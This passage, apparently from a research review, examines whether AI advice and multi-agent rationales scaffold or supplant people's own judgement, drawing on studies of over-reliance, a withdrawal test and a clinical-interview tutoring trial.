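| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice therefore replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have skipped. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

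Financial penalties helped to some extent. In the experiment with reminders, people facing a penalty asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without one, and more of their answers were right. But they still answered far too often, even though saying "I don't know" every time would have cost nothing. Without AI, they got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which would cost about 3 cents over six questions. With AI, they got 16% right and 76% wrong, which would cost about 36 cents.

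Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice makes people less willing to use their own judgement but not less able to, since a small payment restored some of that willingness. The effect may differ in size in ordinary use, where advice is usually better and people have more reason to accept it. The experiments also used only one AI, which gave brief answers, and never varied whether it gave reasons.

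The researchers suggest that a single decisive answer is riskier than a web search, because a search may turn up conflicting sources that make people pause. A panel that shows its disagreements might also make people pause, but the researchers did not test one.

### Scaffolding and the withdrawal test

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced scaffolding in 1976, in a study of how a tutor helps young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor handles the parts a child can't yet manage and leaves the rest to the child. Scaffolding is support that a tutor fits to the learner and withdraws as the learner needs it less. Supplanting means doing the reasoning for the person.

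*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) cites David Krakauer's similar distinction between "complementary" tools, which leave people with a lasting skill, and "competitive" tools, which do the job without passing on the skill.

The same rationale can scaffold a user's judgment or supplant it. For example, an agent planning a museum visit might write that it used the standard child rate because the request does not mention residency. One teacher may learn from this to ask about residency on every future trip, while another may learn only that the agents handle such details. Both pay the right price this time, but the second may not think to ask about residency when planning a visit without agents.

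The test is therefore how well people reason once the aid is gone. Researchers need to compare them with people who never had it, because practice alone can improve performance:

$$R = P_{\text{had the aid}} - P_{\text{never had it}},$$

where each $P$ is a group's average score on new problems that it solves unaided. A positive $R$ is evidence of scaffolding. A negative $R$ suggests that the aid replaced practice that people needed. If $R$ is close to zero, the aid left no lasting mark, however useful it was at the time.

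The timing and content of the test also matter, because someone could pass an immediate test on the same material by remembering what the AI wrote. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a demanding standard called delayed unaided judgement. To meet it, people must assess new claims about unfamiliar topics months after practice and without the assistant, and accept them, reject them or withhold judgement as the evidence warrants.

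Supplanting is not always a loss. A parent who will organise only one school trip has little need to become good at reading price lists. Supplanting matters more for people who will later have to decide alone or catch the agents' mistakes.

### Do rationales scaffold?

The claim that rationales act as scaffolding depends on four premises:

1. Users read the rationales.
2. Reading them prompts users to compare the reasons with what they already know.
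3. The comparison moves users towards the right answer.
4. The ability to reason this way lasts after the rationales are gone.

Losses compound across the four steps. If each step worked for 80% of the users who reached it, 41% would complete all four (0.8⁴).

Many users may read only one agent's rationale, or none. Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, watched 18 knowledge workers discuss a problem from their jobs with agents playing a designer, an engineer and a machine-learning researcher. Nearly all the workers spent more than half of the conversation with a single agent. This may not apply to short rationales, because the software partly decided which agent spoke, and a rationale beside an answer may be harder to miss than a turn in a long chat. In the hiring experiment, a single line of reasoning was enough to affect people's decisions,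 which suggests that people do take in short rationales, though perhaps not critically.

Even people who read a rationale may check only whether it agrees with them. Eighteen of the 20 job seekers in Bhattacharya and Verbert's study linked their trust to how well the system explained their fit for the job, and its assessment often matched their own. The workers in Adavi and colleagues' study also trusted suggestions they were already considering. Checking for agreement doesn't reveal a mistake that the user and the agent share. A rationale can also lead users to neglect their own knowledge, as it did for the hiring participants.

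A defender of rationales could reply that their wording matters. A teacher who sees "all 50 children live in the state" labeled as an assumption has a reason to check it against the class. The job seeker who turned down the PhD shows that people can make such comparisons without being prompted. But neither example shows how often a typical rationale leads people to make them.

Comparing rationales can also lead users away from the truth. They may give up a sound belief for a fluent argument, or reject a sound argument because it conflicts with a mistaken belief. In the used-car experiment, every group would have done better by following the overall verdict. The best counterevidence comes from the law-school questions, where rationales that students could check against the text helped them both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. Comparison therefore plausibly helps users judge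 correctly when they can check the reasons given, but this is doubtful when they can't.

It follows that exercising more agency does not guarantee better decisions. A designer who cares about both has to measure both.

### After the help stops

The claim that the ability lasts has the least evidence. No published experiment appears to have compared a panel that shows rationales with one that doesn't and then tested how people reason on their own. Researchers have mostly compared people who had AI help with people who did not, which can show whether help in general tends to supplant people's own reasoning, but not whether rationales change that.

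The best-known result comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that both groups took unaided. *Verification Learning Theory* notes that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop in exam scores. $R$ is therefore clearly negative for answers and close to zero for hints. The hints seem not to have supplanted the students' reasoning, but the result doesn't show that they improved students' mathematics more than ordinary practice would have.

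*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar reversal. People with AI solved more of the first 12 problems than a control group, but solved fewer and skipped more after the researchers removed the AI. Part of this reversal may arise because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the control group but kept those who had reached three only with the AI's help.

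Two other studies found little lasting effect on average. *Verification Learning Theory* cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. In the game study, people who had AI help had no reliable advantage once they played alone. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

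One group in that study did do better alone than people who never had AI. They had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages to the AI, and they held an average of 1.78 more discs per unaided game. This fits the idea that people keep a skill when they put their own reasoning into words. But nobody assigned them to think aloud, and people who do so may learn faster anyway.

The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles. In the final phase, when no AI was available, people who had earlier asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles from the start.

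*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that part of the gain from AI carried over to questions that participants answered without it, with modest improvements for people with less education and no sign of harm. However, these questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem, so the paper avoids calling the gain "learning".

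The closest result for a multi-agent display comes from a fact-checking experiment by Han and colleagues. People who had read only debates with correct verdicts were later better at judging new claims without help.

### A tutor who leaves before the exam

*Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, with medical students, of a system designed as scaffolding. The students interviewed a patient played by one agent. A tutor agent asked questions to help them notice missing information, reason about the case and respond with empathy, but it did not reveal the diagnosis. A third agent tracked which parts of the interview the student had covered.

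The researchers assigned 100 students either to this system or to structured case material that revealed information in stages and used no language model. After two learning sessions, everyone took an exam in which they interviewed an AI patient with no tutor present. Ninety-five students completed the study.

| Exam result | Multi-agent system | Structured material |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 71.8% | 55.6% |
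| Communication (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.53 | 2.64 |
| Correct diagnosis | 84% | 86% |

The gain of about 16 points (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 25.1) remained when students no longer had the tutor, so the trial meets the basic condition of the withdrawal test. Most of the gain came from how students conducted the interview. The share who expressed empathy was 31 percentage points higher in the multi-agent group, and more students in that group asked about medication allergies. Clinical reasoning scores differed little between groups, and the multi-agent group was no better at reaching the diagnosis.

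The gain is hard to credit to the tutor because the multi-agent group had also practised twice with an AI patient, and the exam used an AI patient. The other group had practised with case material. Familiarity with the format could explain much of the difference, especially in communication. A better comparison would give both groups the patient agent and only one of them the tutor. Within the multi-agent group, scores on a checklist of expected interview steps fell by an average of 14.4 points from the first learning session to the second.

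The trial also provides little evidence about competing rationales. The agents had different jobs and did not offer rival answers, and the tutor mainly asked for reasons instead of giving them. If the tutor's questions did help, that is evidence for a design in which agents ask for reasons, not for a panel of agents that explain their answers.

### Asking for the user's reasons first

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They consider better explanations and fuller logs necessary but insufficient, because people need critical skills to benefit from an explanation, and heavy AI use may erode those skills. Users rarely examine every detail, and an explanation can be wrong or fix their attention on the AI's answer. An interface also can't do much about the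 fatigue of approving an agent's actions all day, which employers have to address through breaks, training and staffing.

Part of their evidence for erosion comes from users' self-reports and early recordings of brain activity. The mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues is stronger evidence that people can miss out on practice, but its results for hints suggest that this loss depends on the kind of help they get.

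Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users record their own view before they see the AI's, answer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. On a panel, a developer could plant a rationale with a false step. This would measure exercised agency far more directly than a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike the designs that reduce over-reliance.

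*Guided Sensemaking* describes a system built around asking questions first. A student writes a claim in answer to the instructor's question. One agent replies with questions about gaps and assumptions, and another maps the student's claims and evidence. In an example from the paper, a student writes that collaborative documents can be confusing. The first agent asks, among other things, whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the type of document. A third agent adds the student's text to a map of the whole class's arguments only after the student has revised and submitted it.

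The person supplies the reasons and the agents examine them, which reverses the roles on a panel with rationales. Before showing any totals for the aquarium trip, such a system might ask the teacher what the price depends on. If the teacher wrote "the children's ages", an agent could ask whether anything else about the children affects it. The teacher could then ask the same question about the museum.

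Bhatia and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system. A question can also supplant reasoning, because if the agent always notices the gap, the student may never learn to look for one. A first answer is not enough by itself either, since the hiring participants decided before they saw the recommendation and still made less use of what they knew. However, they only had to choose, and writing down a reason might have helped them keep personality fit in mind.

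Structure can also hinder work. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of structure with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap who had Microsoft's Copilot. For the first task, some pairs were asked to talk a plan through aloud and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript, while other pairs worked however they liked. The pairs given this protocol produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality. For the second task, employees worked alone. The best work from those who had learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" was better than the best work from those who had received ordinary technical training.

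Both results are uncertain because the comparison group worked in the morning and the other group in the afternoon, and many people did not hand in a document. Of the 165 participants whom the researchers classified, only 37 used Copilot together as intended, and 77 could not connect with their partner. Everyone had Copilot throughout, so the experiment did not test the withdrawal of support in Wood, Bruner and Ross's sense. It therefore cannot show whether either kind of support left people more capable without it.

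A panel could also make users reason by leaving its disagreements for them to settle. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose showing agents' conflicting rationales as deliberate friction, but they report no experiment with users. Tsuchiya and Baba's results give some reason for caution, because people who saw a dissenting adviser rejected valid corrections as well as bad advice.

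Many users say they want to be challenged. In Adavi and colleagues' interviews, one worker wondered whether the tool would ever call something a bad idea. The agents were unlikely to do so because the researchers had told them to build on one another's responses. Yet the workers also wanted reasons for unfamiliar proposals, so an agent that objects without giving reasons they can check may satisfy the wish for a challenge without changing anyone's mind. Adavi and colleagues also doubt that a permanent devil's advocate would solve the problem, since a colleague who starts as a critic can come to accept an idea during the conversation.

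Some workers imagined using the tool to prepare for meetings, for example by finding weaknesses in a security plan before the security team did. Such a meeting would be a small withdrawal test, because the worker would have to defend the plan without the agents.
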